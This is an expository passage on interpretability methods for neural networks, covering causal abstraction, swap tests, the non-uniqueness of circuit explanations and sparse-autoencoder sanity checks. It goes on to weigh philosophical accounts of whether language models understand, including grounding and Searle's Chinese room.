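A slogan can still become a testable claim. McCoy and colleagues started from the idea that GPT-4 produces probable text and predicted that it would decode ciphers more accurately when the hidden message was likely than when it was unlikely. Equal accuracy would have proved them wrong. "It plans ahead" became testable too, once researchers found features for a rhyme that Claude had yet to write. Readers can apply McDermott's warning about names to "autocomplete" and "thinks" by crossing out the word and checking whether the explanation loses any predictions.

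### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) turns the idea of changing part of a network into an exact test. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and matches each of its variables to a place in the network. The researcher then makes the same change in the algorithm and the network. If their outputs agree after every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

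Their example is a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it works in two steps,

S = x + y, then answer = S + z,

and stores S at some location L. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at L. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), but pastes in the saved activations when the network reaches L. In the algorithm, the same swap replaces S = 3 with S = 9, so the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also answers 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

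Swapping the value at L from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) is a weak test of which sum L stores, because each number in the first input is three larger than its counterpart in the second. Replacing the sum of any two numbers therefore raises the total by six, so a network that stored y + z at L would also answer 12. A swap from (7, 9, 0) is a better test because it gives a different total for each pair.

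| What the network stores at L | Answer to (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | After a swap from (7, 9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 12 | 19 |
| Second + third | 12 | 10 |
| First + third | 12 | 9 |
| All three | 15 | 16 |
| First only | 9 | 12 |
| Nothing that it uses | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows how this method improves on probing. A probe might detect x + y in activations that the network ignores, but swapping those activations would leave the answer at 6. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses like these in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that the researchers trained further to add three numbers. At each layer, the model might still hold the numbers separately, or it might have summed two or all three of them.

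An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network only if the network gives the algorithm's answer after every possible swap, which here means a million ordered pairs of inputs. For larger models, researchers test a sample of swaps and report how often the network gives the algorithm's answer. Millière and Buckner explain that a score below 100% means the algorithm is only an approximate abstraction of the network, and that the score measures how close the approximation is.

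Such a score needs a baseline. Suppose the variable is whether adding two digits carries a one. Two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time, so the variable has the same value in two random sums with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or 0.505. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 50%.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on two networks that judged the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread". A version of Google's BERT got 88% of a hard test right, and an older type of network got 46%. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, but showed no such structure in the other network, so the method can give a negative answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalizes the theory to cover deleting and amplifying activations as well as swapping them.

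### One small network, 45,543 explanations

More than one algorithm may qualify as an explanation of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. (The same function can decide whether a phrase like "not bad" is unfavourable.) At least two algorithms always give the right answer. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

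The network had two hidden layers of three units each and 18 connections. Each connection can be kept or cut, which gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible circuits, few enough for a computer to check them all. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

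Researchers can interpret a unit in several ways because they have to decide which activations count as "on". For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes "at least one" if "on" means above 0.5, but "both" if "on" means above 1.5.

The swap test didn't show which algorithm the network used, because two different algorithms passed it perfectly. Between them, they fitted the network in 159 ways. The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic functions and wider layers. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect fits rose from 8 to about 3,700.

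Some of the 45,543 explanations are less troubling than the total suggests, because the same algorithm in two places is counted as two explanations, and a circuit that can do the job alone isn't necessarily the one that does it when the whole network is running. The two algorithms that passed the swap test are harder to dismiss. Toy networks may have unusual spare capacity, since the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions at once, at least up to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to go away in large models has to show why.

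Perhaps there doesn't have to be a single right explanation. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without treating one level as the true one, and they expect the same of neural networks. This doesn't resolve the case of the tiny network, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. A closer parallel, which Méloux and colleagues mention, is classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

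If two algorithms give the same predictions for every input and every edit anyone can make to the network, either works for predicting or controlling it. If their predictions differ for some edit, researchers should try that edit next.

### When the map does the work

In the three-number example, L was a fixed set of units. Real networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. If one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, neither holds p alone, but half their sum equals p. Researchers therefore train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, one of which is meant to match the variable. They swap that coordinate and convert the result back into activations.

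How much freedom the map has matters a great deal. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be anything, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

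The proof works because, if every input leaves its own pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can select activations that make the network give the required answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network's own method no longer matters. Large probes have a milder form of this problem, since they can learn a task that the network never performs.

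The researchers also showed this in practice. In one task, two people called Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% swap accuracy on language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. Linear maps, which can only take weighted sums of activations, came close to 100% only as the model learned the task during training.

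In 1988, Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about physical objects. He argued that if we can label the successive states of an ordinary object however we like, the object runs every simple program.

Allowing only linear maps is an incomplete remedy. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tested the absurd hypothesis that a model picks a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, so that it would write "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model of English works like this, yet a linear map still made the swaps succeed.

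For example, suppose a network has one number g for gender, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another number n for singular or plural. The network writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive, so gender does not affect the verb. For "the man", g = −1 and n = −1. A linear map can re-describe this pair as g and n − g, which gives −1 and 0. If we then replace g with the +1 from "the woman" and keep n − g at 0, converting back gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, and the network writes "are". The verb changes because keeping n − g fixed makes n change with g.

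The second case in *Parasite Features* is more worrying because researchers had taken its hypothesis seriously. A benchmark for interpretability methods proposed that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that supported this. For example, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 while the model adds 27 + 64 should lower its answer from 91 to 81. Swaps like this worked well at the best layer.

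They then deleted the two directions the map had found. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't normally use the directions the map found to carry, even though changing them can control its answer. It isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes make up for a missing part.

### Features in untrained networks

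Sparse autoencoders, such as the one that found Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, need a similar check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. They had another language model describe each feature from sample passages and then use the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

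A network with random parameters can have describable features because every occurrence of a word, such as "whale", starts with the same list of numbers and passes through the same random weights, which leaves a recognisable pattern. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance.

The scores did not capture one difference between the two kinds of network. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, in both early and late layers, whereas in the trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The bridge feature responded to several languages and to photographs, so it is hard to explain as a leftover of the kind found in the random networks.

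In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The table compares these restricted autoencoders' scores with those of normal ones.

| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Normal autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
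| Quality of the features' descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a given concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether the autoencoders could find them. In the more realistic test, the autoencoders captured 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the best design found 43%.

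These results weaken the claim that an autoencoder divides up the activations as the network itself does. A mechanistic explanation needs that claim if it lists the features as the network's parts. The results do not invalidate what edits have shown, such as the one that amplified the bridge feature. In Claude's answer about Dallas, replacing the Texas features with California features produced the one answer that the account predicted, which is stronger evidence for the Texas features than a high description score could be.

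### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem about unrestricted maps. With a suitable map, a researcher can control the network as the algorithm says, so they grant that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this weak sense explains what the network does. People want an explanation so that they can predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen, or after more training, and an arbitrary map doesn't help them do that.

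One example is a child who sees two shapes and then two faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. A child who compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results has a general method. If this child can also tell up from down, the same method should work for a pair of arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation was too broad, and the child was comparing faces instead of using a general idea of sameness.

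The flexible maps for Juana and Kristi fail a test like this. They worked on new sentences, but swap accuracy was low when those sentences also contained new names. Testing on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough. According to Geiger and colleagues, variables that researchers find with linear maps can do better. In one line of work, such variables helped predict whether a model would handle a changed version of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two others when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

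Linear maps are a sensible default because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. But the gender example shows that a linear map can still create a connection that is not in the network. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task.

Better behavioural experiments would help too. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers who look inside networks often treat studies of behaviour as an inferior alternative. Different algorithms fail on different inputs, so a careful study of a model's mistakes can rule out some of them before anyone looks inside the network. For example, pizza networks have trouble with opposite numbers, which would show in their outputs alone.

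### Is a complete account realistic?

Some researchers hope to reverse-engineer whole networks, and critics doubt that this is possible or useful. One objection is that it would take too much computation. Méloux and colleagues could search every circuit in a network with 18 connections, but one with 300 connections has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Researchers use shortcuts for larger networks, but theoretical work that Méloux and colleagues cite suggests that many questions about circuits are hard to answer by any method. They conclude that the evidence may never single out one explanation.

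Hendrycks and Hiscott raised a different objection in 2025, that the field is reductionist. Williams and colleagues reply that looking for mechanisms doesn't require explaining a system by its smallest parts. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and explain it by the opening of ion channels in another. Similarly, a researcher might describe a language model by its features for one purpose and by whole groups of layers for another.

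This is a good answer to the charge of reductionism, but it gives up part of the original ambition. A complete account of Llama 3.1 405B would be about as long as its list of parameters. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and what it can leave out depends on the question. So the complete knowledge of the arithmetic that Guest and colleagues point to doesn't explain why a model gives a particular answer.

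A more realistic aim is to explain one behaviour at a time and give an honest estimate of how much the explanation covers. Attribution graphs are an example, and their developers found them satisfactory for about a quarter of prompts.

### Five checks

A reader who comes across a claim about how a model works can check five things.

1. Causal test: researchers should have changed the proposed part and seen the output change in the specific way they predicted. Swapping shows that the part can control the answer, and deleting it helps to show whether the model needs it. Llama's carry directions passed only the first of these tests.
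2. Baseline: the same method should do much worse on an untrained network, on random directions, and on a hypothesis that nobody believes. If it also finds that gender controls the number of a verb, its other findings need more support.
3. Range of inputs: the explanation should hold for inputs that differ in kind from those the researchers used to find it, such as new names or currencies.
4. Share of behaviour explained: the researchers should report how many cases the explanation covers and how much of the effect it captures in each, compared with a change that does nothing.
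5. Prediction of failures: someone who knows the mechanism should be able to name inputs on which the model will go wrong, before running it.

The account of the small network that adds modulo 113 does very well, since it passed its deletion tests and covers every possible sum. It is weakest on the last check, because the trained network rarely makes a mistake. The account of Claude's addition passes the causal test with one wrong prediction, but it describes only part of what happens between the question and the answer. Even the first check can't be applied to "it's autocomplete" or "it thinks" until someone says which part of the model to change.

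How much an explanation must cover depends on its purpose. One well-tested case is enough to show that Claude can work out an answer through an intermediate step. A developer who wants to promise that a model will never help with a certain kind of attack needs a far more complete explanation, because any mechanism it leaves out could lead the model to help.

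## Which mechanisms would count as understanding

If researchers had a complete and well-tested explanation of how a language model adds two numbers, two people could accept every detail and still disagree about whether the model understands addition. By "understands", one might mean that it gets sums right in a wide range of cases, and the other that it knows what numbers are.

A mechanism can settle whether a model understands only if we have already said what understanding is. The main accounts treat understanding as an ability, as a way of connecting what one knows, or as a link between words and the world. The philosopher John Searle thought that, whatever understanding is, running the right program is not enough to give it to a machine.

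### Understanding as an ability

On the ability account, understanding something means being able to perform well and flexibly with it, no matter what mechanism produces the performance. Someone who understands fractions can halve a recipe, find the mistake in a friend's working and say which of two discounts is bigger.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego applied this kind of standard in a *Nature* commentary arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. This claim is broader than saying that a model understands any one subject, but the reasoning is the same. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their remark that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". Chen and colleagues think that people's words and the problems they solve are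 evidence enough, and that the same should hold for machines.

Chen and colleagues look for breadth (abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each), according to Johnson, who reported on their commentary for the university. They don't require perfection or human-like methods. They divide the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which was more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The second level is expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues held that models had reached the first two levels. The proofs of famous conjectures later in 2026 are evidence about the third.

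Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. Developers optimise models to produce text that seems thoughtful, so such text is weak evidence of thought. This is a good objection to using conversation as a test, or any exam that developers can train for. But teachers also train pupils for exams, and they get round the problem by setting questions the pupils haven't seen. An open conjecture can serve the same purpose, because developers could hardly have trained a model on the answer.

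Salvaggio also recommends saying that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law, even when it passes the bar exam. One reason is that legal work requires valuing truth, and current models don't behave as if they do, which further tests could check. Another reason is that a model can write about police brutality without ever having felt a baton, and no test of its writing will change that. The ability account leaves out experience, so people who think that understanding some subjects requires it will find the account too weak.

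The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, raises the old objection that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test. Like Ned Block's imaginary machine, the table shows that good performance can't be the definition of intelligence, though it can still be evidence of intelligence.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the commentary's question than to its argument. "General" intelligence is hard to define. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later call it anthropocentric to require a body, even though people use their bodies for some of those tasks. Asking whether a model understands one subject, such as addition or the streets of Manhattan, avoids much of this difficulty.

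For the ability account, the most relevant evidence comes from behavioural tests with altered rules, new names or forced detours. Evidence from inside the network helps indirectly, because an ability covers cases that nobody has tried, and a researcher who knows the mechanism can better predict what the model will do in them. The taxi model trained on shortest routes seemed to know Manhattan until researchers forced it off course. When Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later looked inside it, they could reliably identify the taxi's position at only about an eighth of the intersections. Anyone who had known this beforehand would have had reason to expect the model to fail on detours.

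### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. A student can pass a history exam by memorising dates without seeing why one event led to another. On this structural account, we should look for a model's understanding inside its network. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding.

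The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which one feature responds to the many forms a thing can take. The main example is Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to photographs of it. Another feature, for eyes, responds to descriptions of eyes, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes.

The middle tier is understanding the state of the world. The model connects its concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and in the best cases keeps those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its internal board.

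Principled understanding is the highest level, in which a network replaces a collection of memorised cases with a rule that generates them all. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the network that first memorised sums modulo 113 and then came to compute them with trigonometry. They argue that the trigonometric method meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. The identities it uses are true, they connect thousands of separate sums, and they give the right answer to sums the network has never seen.

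But that network can do nothing else. It can't read a clock or say how its answers would differ if the cycle had 12 numbers. It has the highest kind of understanding on the structural account but hardly any on the ability account. Beckmann and Queloz partly answer this objection by calling such understanding "crystallized", because it stays fixed once training ends. "Fluid" understanding would mean finding a new principle for a new kind of problem, and the addition circuit is no evidence of that.

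They also consider a harder objection. An atmospheric simulation contains jet streams, in the sense that a meteorologist could find them in its numbers, but few people would say that it understands them. Why, then, say that Othello-GPT understands its board? They answer that the network stores the board in a form that simple probes can read, and that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so plotting them roughly reproduces the grid. They add that editing this stored board changes the network's moves.

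The edits are the best evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but a climate model would pass the same test, because moving the jet stream in a simulation would also move the simulated storms. So the structural account probably has to require more than internal structure that affects the output. One possible requirement is that the system can use the structure for many different tasks, which would bring the structural account closer to the ability account.

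Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model that reaches a higher tier still uses heuristics and memorised fragments alongside its more sophisticated mechanisms. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to take a shortcut late in the game even though it represents the board internally. People who rely on a model therefore can't tell from a correct answer alone whether it came from a principle or a shortcut, and the model may use a shortcut on the next question.

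The evidence for the structural account comes from probes, edits and circuits, all of which have difficulties. A high exam score would be only weak evidence, because a student can also get one by memorising the dates.

### Words and the world

On the grounding account, a network might have thousands of well-connected concepts and still not understand what any of them is about. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes this question and repeats Harnad's comparison with learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more Chinese words and never to the things they name. The essay adds that patterns of use can reveal that two words have similar meanings,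 but not what those meanings are. The octopus argument rests on much the same worry.

Harnad's solution was to tie some basic symbols to things the system can sense and sort, and to build the rest from those. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn from text alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The best test for this version of the account would be whether a model that accepts images can pick out something it knows only from descriptions. A model that has received only text would fail by definition.

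Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think this standard is too demanding, because people don't meet it either. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

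Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Likewise, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world doesn't prevent its words from referring. Its training text consists of words that people have used to talk about real things, and reference depends on whether the model counts as a member of their community.

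*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that this theory of names has a further condition. Saul Kripke, one of its founders, held that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for whatever the others use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen had already considered this condition. They find it plausible that some minimal intention is necessary and leave open whether models can have it. But they warn against asking more of a model than of a small child, who can refer to things without being able to say anything sensible about speech communities.

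Evidence that a model defers to other speakers would be more relevant to whether its "Peano" refers to Peano than a circuit diagram, which could not settle the question. For example, the model might change how it uses "beech" after reading that botanists use the word differently. But even clear evidence of deference would prove little about understanding, because a person can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

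In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for the link to the world in the model's internal states instead of its words. They rely on a theory of biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is why evolution kept hearts. Training likewise keeps some internal states and discards others according to their effects. If training kept a state because it tracked whether a disc was on D4, tracking that disc is the state's function, and the state is wrong whenever it is active and D4 is empty.

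According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human feedback, although they think some models can achieve this kind of grounding in limited areas without it. Feedback helps their case because a person can reject an answer that is likely as text but false about the world. To support their account, researchers would therefore have to study a model's training history as well as its activations, and show which successes led training to keep a particular internal state.

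They decline to say whether any of this amounts to understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what purpose the grounding serves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding explains how an internal state can be wrong. The number on a broken thermometer is wrong only because the thermometer is supposed to show the temperature. Without a similar standard, a network's states would have causes and effects but would never be right or wrong about anything.

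### The Chinese room

Searle's argument is meant to apply to any program, however capable or well organised. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because its programmers had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants.

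Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to pass out in response to which others. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and he is passing out the answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he has everything that a computer running the rules as a program would have. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

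The most common answer is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scrap paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises all the rules and does the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know that the story is about hamburgers. Searle also complained that the systems reply begs the question, since the only reason it offers for crediting the system with understanding is that the system gives the right answers.

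In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Searle had misunderstood the systems reply, because nobody thinks the rest of the system gives the man himself new powers. The step from the man to the system is indeed the weak point in Searle's argument. If someone asks the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no, but if someone asks in Chinese, he follows the rules and passes out the characters for "yes", as a native speaker would. Searle trusts the English answer, but it comes from the part of the man that speaks English, and the question was about the part that produces the Chinese answers.

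The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by Cole that supports the same conclusion. In it, each of your neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. None of them understands English, and they mistakenly find it incredible that together they produce someone who does.

The size of a modern model also makes Searle's Chinese room hard to picture. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. A man doing one operation a second would need about 26,000 years to produce a single token, so it's unclear whether anyone's intuitions about him are reliable. Searle wrote to Dennett that the size of the program makes no difference, and his argument doesn't depend on it, but much of the argument's appeal comes from picturing a man with a rule book.

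This leaves open whether the system understands Chinese. Similarly, *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the Chinese room as the task of explaining how a system could understand when the part that handles the symbols doesn't.

Searle thought machines could understand in principle, if they had the same causal powers as brains. To tell whether a machine had those powers, he needed to know which features of brains produce understanding, and neuroscientists can't yet say. On his view, nothing researchers find in a model's program could be evidence that the model understands. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the encyclopedia notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the restated version. Someone could hold that a program can produce understanding without producing any experience.

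### One method of adding, four verdicts

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum on one path and finding its last digit on another. This explanation is incomplete, but suppose that what it describes is accurate and that Claude gets every two-digit sum right. Whether Claude understands addition then depends on which account of understanding we use.

| Account | Does Claude understand addition? | What could change the verdict |
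|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes, for sums of this size | Failures on longer sums or on questions about addition |
| Structural | In part | Finding that one general rule produces the answers, or that most are memorised |
| Grounding | The two paths don't settle it | Evidence about what the numerals connect to |
| Searle's | No | Nothing about the program |

On the ability account, understanding addition takes more than getting sums right. Someone who understands addition and has worked out 36 + 59 also knows, without adding again, that 59 + 36 gives the same result and that 37 + 59 gives one more. If Claude got these relations wrong, the case that it understands addition would be weaker, even if it got every sum right.

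The structural verdict is the hardest to reach. The last-digit path is a memorised table, but the network has in effect picked up a general fact about addition, that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. A table of 100 pairs of digits therefore gives the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The network seems to lack a carrying rule that connects the units to the tens. It relies instead on an estimate, which has to be within five of the right answer. If the right answer is 95, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, the nearest number ending in 5, and an estimate of 101 would lead to 105. A child who forgets to carry would also answer 85, but forgetting to carry would not produce 105. Mistakes of ten in both directions would therefore be a sign of the network's method.

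On the grounding account, the same addition circuit might count as understanding in one context but not in another. When Claude uses it to predict the minute at which an astronomical observation ended, the numbers in the table come from someone's measurements. In a bare sum, it is unclear what the numerals should connect to, since the number 59 can't be seen. On Harnad's version, the test might be whether a model that accepts images can match "59" to a picture of 59 dots. On Mollo and Millière's version, it matters that training kept the digit features because they led to correct totals.

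Searle wrote that his adding machine understands nothing, and that we say it "knows" how to add only because we extend our own purposes to our tools. He would have said the same of Claude doing addition.

### Would people pass?

People add in several ways too. Some carry the one, while others round 59 up to 60 and subtract one at the end. Most learned a table of digit sums by heart, much like the one in Claude. Plenty of adults who carry correctly would struggle to explain why it works. If memorised parts ruled out understanding, few people would understand addition.

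Chen and colleagues similarly argue that models' confident falsehoods don't show a lack of intelligence, since people have false memories and biases and we still consider them intelligent. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that models make quite different mistakes from people. That difference is a reason to be careful about where we rely on models, but not yet a reason to deny that they understand the things they get right.

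Requiring contact with the world is equally awkward. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside only through a screen of text. Izzy learns to use the screen and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would think he means it. If a model's words lack meaning because the model has only ever received text, then Izzy's words lack meaning too. We may be more generous to Izzy because he has a human brain, but then our judgement rests on his brain rather than on sensory contact.

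Searle's standard is the only one that people are sure to pass, because he assumed from the start that brains produce understanding. He called this an empirical fact, and hardly anyone would dispute it. But the assumption gives no way to check a doubtful case.

### Mechanisms unlike ours

Language models differ from people in how they learn and how they are built. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, points out that young children hear at most a few thousand words a day and learn by constantly interacting with other speakers. At 5,000 words a day, a child would hear about 18 million words in ten years, and Llama's training text was more than 800,000 times as long. The transformer also has nothing like the brain's specialised areas or its many types of synapse. Popescu-Belis concludes that language models are a poor model of how people use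 language, but may understand language "in their own ways".

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. Vannacci argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, but that we have another explanation for language models, since we know they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens. On this view, to show that a model is intelligent, someone would have to find behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

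No machine could meet this condition, since a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People would also fail it once neuroscientists had explained the brain, though that explanation would presumably not stop anyone from understanding things. The mechanism Vannacci describes is also only the training objective, which is the same for a network that memorises sums and one that calculates them.

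Maudlin's argument is better because it treats the human mechanism as evidence. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and we have good reason to think that other brains work roughly like our own. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not once the shopper learns that many people have worked hard to make convincing fakes. Good answers from a machine are weaker evidence of understanding for the same reason, and treating them that way isn't prejudice against machines.

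The less we depend on behaviour alone to judge whether a model understands, the less it matters that the model isn't human. Someone who has found Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and edited it doesn't need to assume that the network resembles a brain. Whether an unfamiliar mechanism that passes such tests counts as understanding depends on the account of understanding we use, and brains aren't part of either the ability account or the structural one.

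Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that human-like performance need not mean a human-like mind, and recommend judging each capacity separately. This matters most when a test relies on facts about people. A graduate who passes the bar exam can almost certainly tell when a client is leaving something out, because people who can do the first can usually do the second. The exam doesn't test the second ability, so a model that passes must be tested for it separately.
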